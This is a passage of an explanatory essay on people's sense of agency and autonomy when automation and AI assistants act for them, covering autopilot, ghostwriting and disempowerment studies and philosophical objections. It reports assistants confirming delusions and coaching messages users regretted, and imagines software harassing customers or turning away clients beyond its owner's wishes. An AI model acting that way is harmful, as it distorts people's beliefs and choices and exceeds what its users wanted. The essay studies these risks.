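Researchers often measure it by showing people a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds and asking where the hand was when they pressed the button or heard the beep. They also ask about presses that cause no beep and beeps that nobody caused, to find out how accurate people's timing normally is. Suppose someone judges a press to be 15 milliseconds later when it causes a beep than when it doesn't, and a beep to be 45 milliseconds earlier when she caused it than when she didn't. Her total binding is the sum, 60 milliseconds.

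A simpler but less robust method is to ask people how long the interval lasted, which leaves their eyes free for another task. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used it with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in flying. The participants supervised a simulated aircraft that had to change course when another aircraft appeared in its path. The researchers varied how much the autopilot did.

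| Level of automation | Who chose the new heading? | Who entered it? | Who pressed the button to carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Third | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Highest | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay between the command and the message. When the autopilot did more, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings of how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

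The third level resembles an approval step. Participants pressed the same button at the first three levels, but felt less responsible when the autopilot had already made the choice. That feeling was accurate because they had done less, so it isn't evidence that automation misled them about their role.

The experiment was small, and automation had no significant effect on estimates of the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. The researchers found strong correlations between each person's time estimates and ratings, but each was based on only four points, one for each level.

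### Can software help people and leave them feeling in control?

Coyle and colleagues used the same method to study software that helps people move a mouse pointer to its target. People kept a strong sense of agency up to a certain level of assistance, beyond which their sense of agency fell significantly.

In some tasks, help from software even increases people's sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people followed a moving target with a joystick while software did part of the steering. Their sense of agency rose as the software did more, and began to fall only when the level of automation exceeded 90%.

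The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the autopilot results. Ueda's participants steered continuously and may have felt that good tracking was their own success, while Berberian's lost whole steps of the task, starting with the decision about where to go. A review, *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describes another experiment in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more options.

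A designer could therefore make people feel more in control without giving them more control. The feeling might still be useful, for example if it keeps an operator interested in her work, but it is a poor test of who is making the decisions.

Intentional binding may not measure the feeling, either. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which binding also occurred when people merely watched an action, and others in which it didn't correlate with how much agency people reported. In the researchers' own work, people showed more binding when they tapped their skin than when they pressed a button, but tapping didn't make people feel more in control when they played a simple game. Berberian's conclusion is more secure than most because the ratings and the time estimates agreed.

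### Who wrote the postcard?

People can also put their name to a text they don't see as their own writing. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to produce four postcards each about an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. For the other three, they edited up to 30 words of a text by OpenAI's GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 texts, or were given one without a choice.

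Participants tended to think the AI's texts should belong to the AI. Being able to edit made them feel more in control, but it didn't significantly change whose text they thought it was. The website had a blank field for the author's name. For each way of producing the postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI there. Most gave just their own name.

A name on a postcard usually tells the reader who is sending it, so signing one isn't necessarily taking credit for someone else's work, even if it looks that way. Someone who signs a birthday card, for example, isn't claiming to have written the printed verse.

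The form probably mattered too. In a second experiment, 96 people received ready-made texts and chose the author or authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". This time, 71 of them (74%) named the AI. The researchers had also told them who wrote each text, so the list may not explain the whole difference. Still, the first experiment doesn't show that most people want to hide an AI's contribution.

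The second experiment also included a supposed human ghostwriter called Sasha, whose texts came from the same AI. Draxler and colleagues report that people were much more willing to credit a human than an AI, but 79 people credited the human and 71 credited the AI. That difference is too small to support the very strong statistical result the paper gives. People felt slightly more ownership of a text when they thought an AI had written it, and some described AI as a tool, like a word processor.

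Authorship matters more in some texts than others. Readers of a weather report may not care who wrote it as long as it's right, but readers of an apology want to know that the sender meant it. The sender can mean it even if they wrote none of it.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), the largest study of how people defer to an assistant in ordinary use, is mainly about control and autonomy. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

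They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. A conversation usually doesn't reveal what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each problem:

- Reality distortion potential, such as when the assistant confirms a delusion.
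- Value judgement distortion potential, when someone leaves moral judgements to the assistant.
- Action distortion potential, when someone hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner.

One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which people had malicious aims. A stronger model rated the potential for each kind of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret, and for circumstances that might make it more likely, such as a personal crisis.

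| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe value judgement distortion potential | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe action distortion potential | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% |
| Signs of actual value judgement distortion | none found |
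| Severe vulnerability in the person | about 0.3% |

Milder cases were more common. The researchers report 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, 7,883 for value judgements and 13,172 for actions. These would be about 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9% of the sample. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

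The summaries include about 50 worrying cases in which people sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". These people were in control in the narrow sense that they could have refused to send the message, but it didn't feel like their own.

### How much harm does this show?

The figures for disempowerment potential don't measure harm. Someone who repeatedly asks an assistant what to say to her landlord may get good advice and be glad she followed it. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient's relationship with her doctor, who knows more and controls access to medicines. This creates a potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest.

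Signs of actual harm are more informative but also hard to interpret. A man who regrets sending a message because his girlfriend left him might have been delighted with it if she had stayed. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow what happened next or find out what people would have done without the assistant. Some might have asked a friend and received worse advice.

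Sharma and colleagues think they probably underestimated actual disempowerment, because people may not notice it or may never return to complain. That is plausible, but mistakes by the model that rated the conversations could have inflated the figures. In a test, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small error rates also matter when the problem is rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

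The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. People may like having their beliefs confirmed and their decisions made for them, or many of the conversations may have been helpful. We can't tell how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

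Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but rated those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements well below average. That makes sense, because someone who regrets sending a message knows something went wrong, whereas someone who has accepted a false belief doesn't. A company that relied on ratings to find harm would miss cases that users hadn't noticed.

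### Does deferring make people less autonomous?

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who does could argue as follows:

1. A person is autonomous to the extent that she acts on aims and judgements she endorses.
2. To endorse a judgement, she has to weigh it against what she cares about.
3. When she defers to an assistant, she accepts its judgement without weighing it.
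4. People increasingly defer to assistants on matters that are important in their lives.
5. So assistants are making people less autonomous.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second is too demanding. Most people have never weighed up whether cruelty is wrong, but they certainly endorse the judgement that it is. A better version would require only that she could reconsider the judgement and would if she had a good reason.

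That change weakens the third premise. A vegetarian can accept an assistant's restaurant recommendation without a thought and still be ready to reject the next one if the restaurant serves only meat. Her autonomy is at risk if she has stopped noticing such reasons, or no longer trusts herself to act on them. Lanier similarly warned that people would unknowingly limit themselves to what software could represent.

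The argument also leaves out the ways software can influence people who don't defer to it. In the 2026 writing experiment, opinions shifted even among people who had accepted none of the assistant's words. These people hadn't handed over any decision, so a rule against deferring wouldn't have protected them.

The evidence for the fourth premise is suggestive. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But people choose which conversations to rate, and the kind of person who rates them may have changed. The researchers found that the rise wasn't only due to more conversations about personal subjects, but they couldn't identify its cause.

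*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Participants associated dependence with constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing over tasks, and described a loss of ability and confidence. Their accounts don't establish that chatbots caused the loss, though in two of Liu's experiments people gave up on more problems after losing access to a chatbot. Someone who uses an assistant more than she thinks she should is failing to follow an aim she endorses, even if all its answers are good.

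### Don't all tools shape the people who use them?

Maps, clocks and writing have all changed how people think and what they can do unaided, but not every such change reduces autonomy. Otherwise, a person with no tools would be the most autonomous. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but has GPS, and so can still go where she wants.

This objection defeats any argument that relies only on software changing people. It is less effective against the argument about judgement, because a map helps someone reach a place she has chosen, while an assistant may also tell her where she should want to go. Friends, newspapers and priests do that too, but a person with several friends will hear several opinions, and one friend's prejudices affect only a few people. If millions of people ask the same assistant whether to forgive a partner, any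 bias in its answers will push them all in the same direction.

### Could an assistant be part of a person's own thinking?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that thinking doesn't have to happen inside the head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so its contents can count as his beliefs. On this view, someone who consults a software assistant may be using part of their own mind rather than deferring to something outside it.

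The comparison with Otto's notebook fits some uses of an assistant better than others. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also wrote down the address because he had already accepted it. An assistant that reminds someone of her own notes is quite similar. But if it gives her a new opinion about her sister, she hasn't already accepted that opinion, and a company she has never dealt with directly may have influenced it when training the model.

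Even if an assistant is part of a person's mind, that doesn't make her autonomous. Suppose a stranger could write in the notebook Otto uses as his memory. Otto would believe the new entries as readily as his own, so the stranger could send him anywhere. The more closely a person's thinking depends on an assistant, the more it matters who can change its answers.

### What if people choose to delegate?

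A self-employed plumber who hates bookkeeping may let software send his invoices so that he can spend his evenings with his children. He gives up control over the invoices and gains control over something he cares about more. Chin and colleagues make the general point that losing control at a lower level doesn't have to mean losing it at a higher one.

This is the best of the three objections, and it shows that the original argument is too broad. A person can decide once, for good reasons, to trust a delegate, without weighing each of the delegate's later judgements. Insisting that the plumber check every invoice would show little respect for his own view of how to spend his life.

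But the objection covers only what he has chosen. If an update switches on an assistant that also decides which customers he should answer first, he hasn't agreed to that by leaving the setting alone. Small tasks can also involve larger aims. He may think of replying to customers as routine, then discover that the assistant has been turning away the elderly neighbours he went into business to help.

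### What makes delegation harmless?

A plumber who uses invoicing software has little to worry about if it reliably does what he wants. A program that collects every payment but harasses customers doesn't meet that condition, because he doesn't want his customers harassed. He also needs some way to find out when the software fails, such as a complaint or a missing payment.

Giving up a skill to software is less of a problem if the person will seldom need it. Few drivers need to navigate by the stars, but a sailor crossing an ocean might if her electronics failed. People also need some skills to check the software's work. A plumber who no longer understands his own prices can't tell whether the invoices his software prepares are right.

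Finally, he needs to be able to stop using the software. An off switch may not be enough if nobody else has the customer records or knows how the invoices work. Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of control, and a man who can't manage without his software has lost some of that ability, even if the software still does exactly what he first asked.

Invoices meet these conditions fairly easily, because the plumber can compare a bill with the work he did. Advice about whether to leave a partner is much harder to check. A woman who follows it never finds out how the other choice would have gone, so she can't track how often the assistant is right. She may also be unable to go back. She can still use an assistant to think through the decision, but she has far less reason to let it decide than the plumber has to let software send his bills.
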